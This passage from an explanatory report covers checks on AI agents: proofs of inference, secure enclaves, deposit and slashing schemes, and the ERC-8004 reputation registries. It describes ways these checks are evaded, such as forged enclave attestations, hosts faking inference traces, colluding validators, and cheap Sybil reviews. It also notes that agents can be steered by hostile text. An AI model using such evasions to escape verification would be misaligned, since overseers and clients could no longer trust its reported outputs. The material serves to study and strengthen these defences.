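3. The program runs the model and has the hardware sign the measurement together with hashes of the prompt and the reply.
4. The checker verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the processor's key up to the manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia.
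5. The checker compares the measurement with that of the published program. This is useful only if someone has read the program and confirmed that it does what its publisher claims.

A large model runs on a GPU, so the GPU needs its own protected mode and attestation. A contract on a ledger can do the checking in steps 4 and 5. Allen and colleagues describe a design in which the ledger first records commitments to the model and the input. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the computation and post the result with the hardware's signature. The contract only has to check signatures, which takes far less work than checking a proof of inference.

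Zhu, Yin and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs in 2024 and found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown came mainly from encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, and was almost zero for larger models and longer texts.

Enclaves also provide privacy that proofs of inference do not. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from the customer, but the host still sees the prompt. An enclave can hide both the prompt and the weights from the machine's owner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this approach as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data. An enclave can also hold an agent's private key, so that the agent can sign payments but not even its operator can take the key.

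### Physical attacks on enclaves

All of this depends on the signing keys inside the chips staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current DDR5 memory that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. It works against Intel's SGX and TDX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers extracted attestation keys from working, fully updated Intel machines. Such a key lets an attacker sign a valid attestation for a program that never ran inside an enclave. The researchers also showed that the attack undermines Nvidia's protected GPU mode, which relies on the processor's enclave.

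Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans to issue a fix. That position is defensible for a large cloud company with guards and locked server rooms. It is much less reassuring for an agent, because the agent's operator often has the best access to the machine and may be the party the attestation is supposed to keep honest. A contract on a ledger cannot distinguish a forged attestation from a real one if both carry a valid signature. It can reject keys that the manufacturer has revoked, but only after someone has discovered that they were stolen.

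Allen and colleagues therefore consider enclaves suitable only where there is reason to trust whoever runs the hardware. In practice, this favours attestations from a few well-known data centres over those from anonymous machines, which makes enclaves less appealing to people who want to avoid depending on large companies.

### Comparing traces of a model's internal values

Other checks require less computation. They rely on different models producing different internal values while computing an answer. The host records some of these values, and the checker looks for any that don't match the claimed model.

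Under TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect introduced in 2025, the host saves a compact code computed from the model's largest internal values. A checker runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the two sets of values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false positives. The code takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

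A method that makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 mistakes a day at a million daily requests. False alarms are tolerable if they only prompt a closer look, but even a very low rate could be unacceptable if each one automatically costs an honest host its deposit. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, avoid the need for a tolerance by fixing the hardware and software so that a disputed request gives identical output when others re-run it, with the host's deposit at stake.

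*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that lets a checker verify a run without a copy of the model. The host commits to the weights in advance, and to all the internal values of each run. The checker picks a random output value and follows a path back through the network, asking the host at each layer to reveal the values and weights on that path and confirming that they are consistent. For Llama-2-7B, the host takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, and the evidence is about 3.4 MB.

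Statistical checks may fail if the host fabricates its trace. Allen and colleagues report strong guarantees when the host runs a different model but records the trace honestly, as a host trying to save money would. A dishonest host could instead try to construct false values that look consistent along any likely path. Several obvious ways of doing this failed in experiments, but a cleverer one might work, and researchers have yet to find a method that needs as little computation and is secure against any forgery. Statistical checks are therefore well suited to catching hosts that substitute cheaper models across millions of small requests, but not to verifying a single decision that controls a large sum of money.

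The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Cost to the host | Delay | Privacy | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 40 to 95 times normal running | Minutes | Can hide the weights from the checker; the host sees the prompt | The cryptography, the checking software, and the link between the fingerprint and the advertised model |
| Proof of sampled layers | Lower, depending on the sample | Shorter | No hiding in *Seal, Then Sample* | The same, and that the host could not predict the sample |
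| Secure enclave | Typically under 7% extra | Almost none | Can hide the prompt and weights from the machine's owner | The chip maker, the attested program, and everyone with physical access |
| Statistical check | Milliseconds per run | Very short; longer if the checker re-runs the text | Reveals some weights, or requires a copy of the model | That the host did not forge its trace |

For most agents today, the practical choice is an enclave in a reputable data centre, supplemented by cheap statistical checks. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense for rare, valuable decisions where the parties don't trust each other's hardware. If proving costs keep falling as they have since 2024, the range of decisions that justify these proofs will grow quickly.

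### A correct run and a good decision

These methods can show that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested for safety. A customer can demand proof that each reply came from a model with the same fingerprint as the tested one. Infobae lists this among the uses that Anthropic foresees for FlashProve. The proof does not help if the evaluators missed a dangerous tendency, because the verified model has the same tendency.

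The proof also covers only the input the host supplied. An operator who wants an agent to approve a bad loan could word the prompt in twenty ways, run the promised model on each, and submit the one approval with its valid proof. To prevent this, the parties have to fix the prompt in advance, along with the model and the seed. The proof also remains valid when an oracle supplies false information from outside.

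A proof of the model's output does not cover the software between the model and the wallet. Even if the proof shows that the model recommended a $2 timetable, the operator can sign a payment for something else unless the contract accepts only the payment named in the proven output. An enclave can be better here because its measurement can cover the whole agent program, not just the model.

Even with all these links in place, a correctly executed run can produce a bad decision. The equation y = F(W, x, r) still holds when the model misreads its instructions or follows hostile text. If a travel agent is deceived into buying useless forecasts, the host could still supply a valid proof of the run behind each purchase.

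## Deposits that are lost for misconduct

A deposit can assure customers more cheaply than proving every run, which a host must pay for even when it is honest and nobody doubts it. The host locks money in a smart contract, and customers accept its replies without proof. If someone later shows that a reply was wrong, the host loses the money. Developers call the deposit a stake and its forfeiture slashing. They call such systems optimistic because a result stands unless somebody objects.

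Suppose the company hosting the travel agent's model deposits $1,900 and promises to run one particular model. A fault is any reply that this model would not have produced from the given prompt and seed. For a day after each reply, anyone can challenge it by making their own deposit, which they lose if the challenge fails. A procedure written into the contract settles the dispute, and the winner receives some of the loser's deposit.

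The host must not be able to withdraw its deposit before the day is over, which is hard to guarantee. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes how a ledger's validators could coordinate to sign conflicting records and withdraw their stakes before anyone slashes them. This can work even if the ledger rewards informers, provided the conspirators also put up enough collateral to deter each other from betraying the scheme.

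### How large the stake must be

Let G be the host's gain from cheating, p the probability that someone catches it, and S the stake. A host that escapes detection keeps G, and one that doesn't loses both the gain and the stake. Its expected profit from cheating is therefore

(1 − p)G − pS

which is negative when S > G(1 − p)/p. If G is $100 and p is 5%, the stake must exceed $95 / 0.05 = $1,900. If the host keeps its gain even after detection, the condition becomes S > G/p. That is often the safer assumption on a ledger, where nobody can reverse a payment.

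| Chance of detection | Stake must exceed, if the cheat loses the $100 gain | Stake must exceed, if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $200 |
| 20% | $400 | $500 |
| 5% | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $9,900 | $10,000 |

The stake also has to cover everything the host could gain before it is slashed. With a $1,900 stake and a 5% chance of detection per job, a host that cheats on one job breaks even. If the same stake backs ten jobs at once and the host cheats on all of them, it keeps $950 on average. Its chance of being caught at least once is about 40%, so it loses only $762 of its stake on average, which makes cheating profitable.

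*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that handle clients' money. As an agent's reputation improves, clients entrust it with more money, so it can steal more. Suppose an agent holds $10,000, could steal 80% of it, and would earn a 5% fee for honest work. Ignoring future business and the cost of locking up capital, theft is more profitable than honesty if the agent's deposit is below $7,500. The model assumes that a thief always loses the deposit, so a real deposit would have to be larger.

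### Why checkers stop checking

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but p depends on whether anyone checks. If re-running the model costs c and catching a cheat pays R, checking is worthwhile only when the host cheats more often than c/R. With c at $1 and R at $950, half of the $1,900 stake, the threshold is one reply in 950. Below that rate, checkers lose money and stop. The host can then cheat safely, at least until checking becomes profitable again.

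*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for checking AI results on a ledger, analyses this as a game between one host and one checker. In equilibrium, the host cheats with probability c/(R + L), where L is the checker's own loss if a wrong result stands, and the checker checks with probability (G + c)/(G + S). With the numbers above and L equal to zero, the host cheats on about 0.1% of replies and the checker examines about 5% of them.

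The stake does not appear in the first formula, so doubling it leaves the rate of cheating unchanged unless the reward rises too. Doubling the stake does let the checker work about half as often. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves more generally that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no scheme has a stable outcome in which the host is always honest and the checkers always check. *It Takes Two* (2024) adds that, as cheating approaches zero, no fixed reward for catching cheats can cover the cost of looking for them.

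Paying checkers more also creates a loophole. A host that sees a challenge coming can report itself first from a second account and collect the reward. If the reward is half of the stake, a host with $1,900 at risk loses only $950, so it would have to deposit $3,800 to restore the original deterrent. The rest of the stake has to go somewhere the host cannot reach. Some systems destroy ("burn") it, while *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, splits slashed stakes equally between a treasury and an insurance pool.

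### Audits, planted errors and attention tests

One remedy is to pay someone to re-run a random 5% of replies. At $1 a check, this adds five cents to the average cost of a reply, and it keeps p at 5% even if cheating is rare. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), which studies networks that process Ethereum transactions in a similar way, points out that somebody still has to fund the audits. An auditor might also take the fee and report "success" without re-running anything.

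Planted errors discourage auditors from approving replies without checking them. The system inserts wrong replies that look like ordinary ones and rewards whoever finds them. If one reply in 100 is planted, a reward of slightly more than $100 makes a $1 check worthwhile even when no host cheats. On average the system pays out more than $1 per reply, so this is no cheaper than paying for every check directly, but an auditor that approves everything without reading it earns nothing. Whoever plants the errors must keep their locations secret and make sure that no customer acts on them.

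Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge". The host first hashes its answer together with its own address and publishes the result. Each checker then hashes the answer with its own address, and must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. A checker must therefore know the answer to find out whether it has to respond. If it fails to respond when required, it pays a penalty, half of which goes to the host and half of which is burned. Checking is the better choice whenever the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of a check. If a check costs $0.001 and that chance is one in 1,000, the penalty must exceed $1.

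This adds an estimated $0.002 to the cost of each request, twice the $0.001 cost of the computation itself. Every checker also has to repeat every run, so the system loses much of the saving that made deposits attractive. The test doesn't stop a dishonest host from privately passing the answer to its friends, either.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When a host and a challenger disagree, the contract can re-run one tiny step of the computation to see who is right, but not the whole model. Both parties therefore record a hash of the computer's memory after each step, then use a search called bisection to find the first step on which they differ. Suppose the computation has eight steps, and the parties agree on the starting point but not on the result.

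1. They compare their hashes after step 4. These match, so the disagreement arises later.
2. They compare after step 6. These differ, so the disagreement arises in step 5 or 6.
3. They compare after step 5. These match, which leaves step 6.
4. The contract takes the agreed state after step 5, carries out step 6 itself, and slashes whoever gave the wrong result.

Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so a computation of four billion steps takes 32 rounds. A party that stops answering loses. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, the proposed standard for agents' records, AgentChain's developers report that their system divides the computation into eight parts each round and so needs 11 rounds for the same number of steps. AgentChain allows 24 hours for challenges, or up to 48 if the network is congested, and the winner collects both deposits and the customer's payment.

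This procedure is hard to apply to a language model. The simple virtual machine that Conway and colleagues used can address 4 gigabytes of memory, while a 7-billion-parameter model took up about 26. They therefore split the search into two phases. The first finds the disputed operation in the model, and during this phase the parties can run the model at full speed on their own hardware. The second finds the disputed instruction within that operation. Allen and colleagues note that updating the memory's fingerprint after every write still makes the method slow for large matrix calculations.

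Bisection needs only one honest challenger. If ten checkers each have an even chance of being dishonest, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%. But the honest checker must also have checked the reply, so the problem of paying for its work remains.

### EigenAI

Alves and colleagues describe EigenAI, a service that runs language models and uses a committee to settle disputes instead. Its stakes come from EigenLayer, a network where people who have staked ether to secure Ethereum can pledge the same ether to back other services.

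1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software version, the type of GPU, the seed and the rules for choosing words.
2. The host runs the model and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts both texts and publishes them on a storage network.
3. A challenge period begins. Anyone can ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen checkers re-run the request with no penalty attached, or file a full challenge.
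4. A full challenge goes to a committee, selected at random in proportion to stake. Each member re-runs the request inside a secure enclave, which receives the decryption key only after attesting to its software.
5. Members vote on whether their output is identical to the host's, byte for byte. If at least two-thirds say yes, the reply stands. Otherwise the host loses its stake and the majority's output replaces the reply. The challenger and the committee each receive a share of the stake.

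A vote on identical bytes works only if honest computers always produce the same output, which rounding normally prevents. Rounded to three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A difference like this can change one word of a reply and then every word after it, so an honest host could lose its deposit because its GPU added numbers in a different order.

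EigenAI fixes the order of additions and requires everyone handling a request to use the same type of GPU. In 10,000 test runs, using 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, every output matched. The restrictions slowed the model by about 1.8%. None of the outputs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so each type of GPU needs its own pool of checkers. The developers also found that faulty memory chips could change the output, which could have led to a host with a bad chip being punished for cheating. EigenAI now requires error-correcting memory.

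Other systems try to relax these restrictions. According to Allen and colleagues, Verde controls the order of operations across different kinds of hardware, while TAO accepts small differences within limits measured for each operation. These limits protect honest hosts from being penalized for such differences, but they also leave dishonest hosts a little room to cheat.

Alves and colleagues emphasise that a single honest checker can detect fraud, but that checker may still lose the vote. Their guarantee assumes that at least two-thirds of the stake is honest, and under the voting rule slightly more than a third of a committee could have an honest host slashed. They also argue that cheating loses money at any reasonable probability of a challenge, but their experiments measure only reproducibility and speed, so that probability is still a guess.

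The system's economic penalties have also lagged behind its technology. When EigenCloud, the platform that includes EigenAI, launched the service in September 2025, it set aside tens of millions of its own tokens, but they could not yet be slashed. The company's own host held the tokens. EigenCloud advised against using the service in production and planned to introduce slashing with the general release.

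### Olas and agents run by several operators

Olas, a network for running agents, uses deposits to keep an agent's operators honest with each other. Each operator runs at least one copy of the agent and deposits money for each copy. In Olas' threat model, typically up to a third of the copies can be malicious without stopping the agent. If a copy detects another departing from the agreed program, it can submit evidence to the ledger to have the offending copy's deposit slashed.

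The agent's owner, who sets it up and can shut it down, also makes a deposit, equal to the largest required for any copy. This gives the owner a reason to release the operators' money at the end. Olas otherwise relies on the owner being honest. The deposits therefore protect the owner's program from the people running it but don't protect outsiders from a harmful program, because nobody loses a deposit if every copy faithfully runs an agent designed to, for example, defraud pensioners.

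### Faults that a contract cannot detect

EigenAI and Olas punish departures from a specified computation, but bad conduct by an agent is much harder to specify. A contract can detect that the travel agent paid a recipient who was not on its list, but a wallet contract could have blocked that payment. Slashing is most useful for faults that can be proved afterwards but not prevented. Harmful advice can rarely be proved, because the harm depends on who received the advice, what they already knew and what happened next.

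In *Accountable Computing On-Chain Contracts for AI Agents Supervision*, Riard (2026) suggests paying agents only for answers that meet conditions written in code. His example is choosing a wine for a group of cryptographers, with limits on price, year and acidity. He acknowledges that this makes economic sense only if writing the conditions costs less than solving the problem, and that some of the cryptography is not ready. The method would also be hard to apply to medical advice, because few people asking for it could write down the conditions for a good answer.

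The alternative is to have people decide. EigenCloud's developers distinguish objective faults from intersubjective ones, which BlockEden.xyz (2025) describes as faults that code cannot prove but everyone would recognise. An obviously false answer might qualify, but people would disagree about many cases of harmful advice.

AgentBond, which its two-person team presented in the *ERC-8004* discussion, applies this approach to agents' work. If the work is bad, the client is compensated from the agent's deposit. In a dispute, three reviewers compare the request with the result, and two votes decide. This may be adequate for a botched translation, but the client profits from a successful complaint, so a fair outcome depends on the reviewers. Anyone else the agent harms receives nothing.

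In *TRUST* (2026), the human auditors who examine an AI system's reasoning also risk losing part of their stake if they disagree with the consensus. The risk is higher for auditors who have often disagreed with it before. This discourages careless voting, but it can also penalise an auditor who notices a subtle danger that the others have missed, so an auditor who expects to be alone has a financial reason to keep quiet.

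### Deposits for anonymous use of a model

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal by Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Vitalik Buterin, would let people pay for a hosted model without revealing who they are or which requests came from the same person. A provider normally deals with abuse by closing the customer's account, but it can't do that if it doesn't know which customer sent a request. The proposal therefore has the customer leave two deposits, and it covers both misconduct that can be proved mathematically and misconduct that somebody has to judge.

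The first deposit pays for use and protects against spending the same credit twice. The customer chooses a secret number k, and each request uses up a numbered ticket with its own secret number a. With each request, the customer sends a hash of a, a number x computed from the message, and y = k + ax. A zero-knowledge proof shows that these numbers are correct and that the deposit covers the request. One pair of x and y isn't enough to calculate k, because many lines pass through a single point. But two requests on the same ticket give two points on the same line, which are enough. If k is 7 and a is 3, the points might be (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is 9/3 = 3, so k = 13 − 6 = 7. Anyone who knows k can claim the deposit.

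For each request, the customer pays a maximum price up front and receives a signed refund for the unused part. With a $100 deposit, a maximum price of 50 cents and an actual cost of 20 cents, refunds raise the number of possible requests from 200 to almost 500.

The second deposit covers violations of the provider's rules, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. The provider judges violations and can burn the deposit but cannot keep it, so it does not profit from false accusations. Each burn appears on the ledger, so the public can see how often a provider burns deposits. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether the burns were justified, because evidence is optional and a customer would have to reveal a private request to contest one. The provider also loses little by burning a deposit, so a careless provider could destroy many innocent customers' deposits before its reputation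 suffered.

Readers of *ZK API Usage Credits* raised other problems. A customer might deliberately reveal k, reclaim the first deposit from another account and leave the provider unpaid, though a delay before anyone can collect the money would help. A former Hugging Face engineer warned that a provider could still link requests using response times and lengths. Another reader noted that the initial deposit is a public transaction, which may identify the customer as a user of private AI services.

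Someone determined to misuse the model can treat the second deposit as a price, because after losing it they can return with new money and a new secret number. The deposit will deter casual abuse, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it for requests where a single answer could do great harm.

### Who loses the money

An agent's deposit normally belongs to its operator, so the model loses no money of its own if the deposit is taken. Mentioning the stake in the model's prompt may or may not make it behave more carefully. According to *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, the usual analysis of incentives weakens when participants are confidently wrong instead of calculating. For example, a travel-booking agent that misreads a date will make the same mistake whether or not $1,900 is at stake.

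The deposit can still influence the operator. If an agent makes a punishable mistake once in 1,000 jobs and someone catches it every time, a $1,900 stake costs its operator an average of $1.90 per job. An operator who earns $1 per job has to find a better model, restrict the agent or give up, while one who earns $5 may treat the losses as a running cost.

A deposit, however large, doesn't deter an attacker who takes over the agent with hostile text, because the attacker keeps the gain and the operator loses the deposit. The risk of losing it does give the operator a reason to invest in security.

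Harm can also exceed any practical deposit. An agent might delete a hospital's records for no gain, leaving the deterrence condition no gain to weigh against the deposit, and a $1,900 deposit would fall far short of covering the damage. When the gain is large, the required deposit soon becomes unrealistic. With a 5% chance of detection, deterring a $1 million theft requires a $19 million deposit.

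Even much smaller deposits exclude people. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1,900 for a day costs only 26 cents, but the operator must first have the $1,900. A large company can back thousands of agents this way, while a student with a good agent and $200 in savings can't take the $100 job. Gatta and colleagues point out that larger stakes also make honest work less profitable, and that a system could offset this by paying a return on stakes. Someone else could lend the student the deposit, but the student would then have less to lose by cheating unless the lender could recover the money.

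## Public records of agents' identity, reputation and payments

An operator who cannot afford a deposit could offer clients a record of good work instead. Online marketplaces keep such records for human sellers, but each marketplace controls its own, so a seller who moves to another has to start again. The proposed standard *ERC-8004* keeps agents' records on a public ledger, where any client or smart contract can read them. People at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The survey *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, since updated) found it on sixteen ledgers.

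### The three registries

Suppose the operator of the travel agent wants to sell its planning service to strangers. The identity registry gives the agent a number, recorded as a unique token that the owner can transfer. The ledger stores the owner's address, a payment address and a link to a registration file. This file, which can be kept on an ordinary web server, contains the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services. Anyone can register an agent by paying the gas fee. Only the owner, or someone the owner appoints, can change the link, and changing the payment address requires a signature from whoever controls the new address.

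When an owner sells an agent, the registry clears the payment address but keeps the reviews, which are attached to the agent's number. A buyer could then switch the agent to a worse model while keeping its good reviews. The original owner could also do this without selling the agent.

The reputation registry stores each review as a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime". A link to a longer review, which may include proof of payment, is kept only in the ledger's log, where smart contracts cannot read it. Anyone can post a review except the agent's owner and the accounts the owner has appointed. Reviewers can withdraw a review, which marks it as withdrawn but does not delete it, and anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the client got a refund.

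These rules have changed twice. In the first draft, from August 2025, an agent that accepted a job authorised the client to review it, and the ratings stayed off the ledger. A later draft kept the authorisation but put a score from 0 to 100 on the ledger. The version now in use requires no authorisation and accepts almost any number, including negative ones. Authorisation let agents decide who could review them, which would have favoured agents with unhappy clients, but without it people who never hired an agent can review it. Neither rule prevents an operator from praising its own agent through other accounts, a weakness acknowledged in the later draft's text on Ethereum Improvement Proposals.

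The third registry is for validation. An agent's owner asks a named validator to check a piece of work, for instance by re-running it with a deposit at stake, and only that validator can post the answer. The standard's developers are still revising this part.

ERC-8004 does not handle payments or penalties, and it has no official way to turn reviews into a score. A contract can retrieve an agent's average rating from the registry, but it has to supply a list of reviewers to include, so the client must already know which reviewers to trust. The standard also cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) is a separate standard under which outside firms check a registered agent's contract code, website and wallet.

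### What the registries contained in May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. The three ledgers held 173,473 registrations. The researchers also fetched the linked files and measured the gas cost of each review. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three ledgers.

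| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

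Most registrations are therefore not working agents. Even the 3% to 15% may be too high, because the researchers counted an agent as offering a service if its file listed one. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents have no file at all, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the registrations. On BNB Smart Chain, 85% of the agents with a usable description share one of two templates about trading.

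Some of this has an innocent explanation. For example, the platform Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses, presumably its users'. Owners may also legitimately reserve a number before launching an agent, but few come back to it. Among agents that got their link after registration, more than 80% on Base and more than 90% on the other two ledgers got it within a day.

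Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, examined the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April. Only 67 listed a service and 628 had a review. Nineteen had a description, a service, a review and a registration on another ledger. One account had written 65.8% of the 980 reviews, and only 18 agents had reviews from more than one account. Mafrur and Khusumanegara stress that this is an early snapshot. The registries have grown quickly since, and Jin and Chen (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, analysed 386,665 identities, but the number of registrations is weak evidence of how many agents are at work.

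### How to fake a reputation

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. Ledgers are especially vulnerable because new accounts are free. The ban on reviewing one's own agent applies to particular addresses, so an operator can evade it by sending a little money to a new account and posting the review from there.

Suppose an agent has four reviews that average 85, and clients hire only agents with an average of at least 90. Two false reviews of 100 raise the average to (4 × 85 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 90. They cost about half a cent on Base. A single review of 110 would have the same effect, because the registry accepts numbers above 100. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the typical agent needs only one extra review of 100 to reach an average of 90.

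A competitor's rating is as easy to ruin. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. This works only on clients that average everyone's reviews. Clients can avoid it by counting only reviewers they trust, but the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

Even honest reviews are hard to combine. Reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for scores on both five-point and hundred-point scales, so a 4 may be good or very bad. On Base, hundreds of entries record an agent's revenue in the field used for other agents' ratings.

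At least 98.7% of the reviews on each ledger cite neither a payment nor a task. Some reviewers may have left out the evidence, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses, and found that only 6.2% had. The others could have used free services or paid in another way, but readers can't tell from the reviews whether they did.

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced the first funds each reviewer's account received and flagged accounts that led back to a common source. This evidence is suggestive, but it can implicate innocent people. A company that sets up wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern, as would an exchange from which many strangers withdraw money, unless the analysis removes it. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged share also amounts to only 45 accounts. The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the case.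 One account on Base reviewed the same agent 1,181 times, and groups of linked accounts worked through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores and tags. Even if many of the flagged accounts are legitimate, a client should not treat their reviews as separate opinions.

The attacks are cheap, but there has been little money to steal. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace. That is still 259 times the cost of a false review, and the ratio will grow if agents handle larger sums while reviews stay as cheap.

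### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- a common test of whether a registered agent is live, with inactive ones hidden from searches;
- a fixed unit and range for each tag;
- medians or trimmed averages, with a cap on each reviewer's influence;
- a link from each review to a payment or a verified task;
- a cost of reviewing that rises with the review's influence;
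- a default filter that treats accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer.

The first two would make the registry more useful at little cost. A single review of −155,000 would have little effect on a median, but an attacker who can supply more than half of the reviews controls the median too. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 reviews on average, so five false ones, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would often be enough.

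Requiring a payment with each review is a limited safeguard against false reviews, because operators can pay themselves. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues describe a group of wallets that made 31.6 million x402 payments into one account, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded them. The paper makes no claim about what the payments were for. The net cost was $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment. At that price, adding a matching payment would raise the cost of a false review on Base by less than 10%.

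The funding filter would count all the customers of one wallet company as a single reviewer, and a patient attacker could evade it by funding each account separately. The most promising remaining defence is to make reviewing expensive. If reviewers have to lock up a deposit in proportion to the value of the jobs that a rating can win, faking the rating stops being profitable. The deposit would also discourage honest clients, who gain nothing from writing a review.

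The researchers disclosed their findings to the standard's proposers and incorporated their feedback into the paper. The proposers had already warned in their drafts that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and they expect other developers to build scoring services on top of the public data. This division of labour is sensible for a standard, but it means that an agent consulting the registry today gets unfiltered reviews, most of them from accounts that appear to be connected.

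None of the six changes stops an operator from abandoning a bad record by registering the agent again under a new number, which costs only the gas fee. Clients can protect themselves by distrusting agents without a history, but this shuts out honest newcomers, including operators who rely on reputation because they can't afford a deposit.

A public record also reduces clients' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public record of which clients dealt with which agents. It proposes a layer that would let agents prove facts such as an audit score without adding to that record. But hiding the connections between accounts would also make coordinated reviewers harder to find.

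### What an x402 payment leaves on the ledger

Payments are harder to fake than opinions in one respect, because money has to move. But the ledger records only the settlement step of an x402 exchange. The stablecoin's contract logs the payer, the recipient, the amount and the payment's one-time number, and the facilitator appears as the sender of the transaction. The ledger doesn't record the initial "Payment Required" reply or whether the server sends the forecast after settlement.

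A settled payment therefore shows that a wallet authorised a transfer and that the money arrived, but not whether the seller delivered anything or whether the forecast was any good. If the seller signed each forecast, a buyer could prove what it received, but a buyer that received nothing would have no signature to show. Gong is right that ledgers make particular claims auditable, which is more modest than making trust unnecessary.

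### Escrow and arbitration

Escrow holds a payment until somebody confirms delivery. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for it. Suppose a client hires the travel agent for $20 to plan a trip. The client locks the $20 in a contract, and the agent submits its plan. An evaluator then either marks the job as complete, which releases the money to the agent, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, the client gets a refund and the agent isn't paid for its work.

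Some agents already use a similar system on Base, the Agent Commerce Protocol from the company Virtuals. Xiong and colleagues found 669 reviews on Base that cited the one-time number of an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone into this protocol's escrow contract. The escrow protects the client, but an outsider often can't tell from the public record which agent the client paid. All deposits go to the same address without a job number, and the agent may collect its fee at a different address from the one in its ERC-8004 entry.

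The client and the agent both depend on the evaluator. A client who chooses the evaluator could pick a friend to reject the work, then keep the plan and get the $20 back. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one group suggests that evaluators put down deposits, wait before taking their first job, and receive jobs at random. As with the checkers of AI replies, a deposit works only if someone can show that the evaluator was wrong. CryptoSlate notes that the standard does not by itself settle disputes or make evaluators trustworthy.

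Arbitration adds a further judgement when the parties disagree. AgentBond, for example, uses a vote of three reviewers. People can assess whether a travel plan met the client's request, which a payment record cannot show. They are slow and need paying, so arbitration suits a $20 plan better than a one-cent forecast. Ledger fees alone could rule out escrow for the forecast, because four steps would cost more than the forecast if each cost as much as posting a review on Base.

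### How much x402 traffic comes from agents

Supporters of x402 often cite the number of payments as evidence that agents are trading. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* repeats an earlier figure from Base of about 165 million payments by more than 480,000 agents. Ling and colleagues counted a similar number of paying addresses on Base (491,587), so the "agents" in such figures may just be addresses. One person or program can control thousands of addresses.

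Ling and colleagues studied x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The ledger does not label these payments, and other services use the same kind of authorised transfer, so the researchers counted only transfers submitted by 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. Without this restriction, the number of payments would have been only 3% higher, but their total value would have been 17 times as large.

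The usual signs of fake trading are of little help here. Like programs that pay themselves to inflate the numbers, real agents are automated, make many identical small payments and often get their money from one company's account. The researchers instead checked whether money ever left a group of wallets with a common source of funds.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
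|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any known group of the payer's | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

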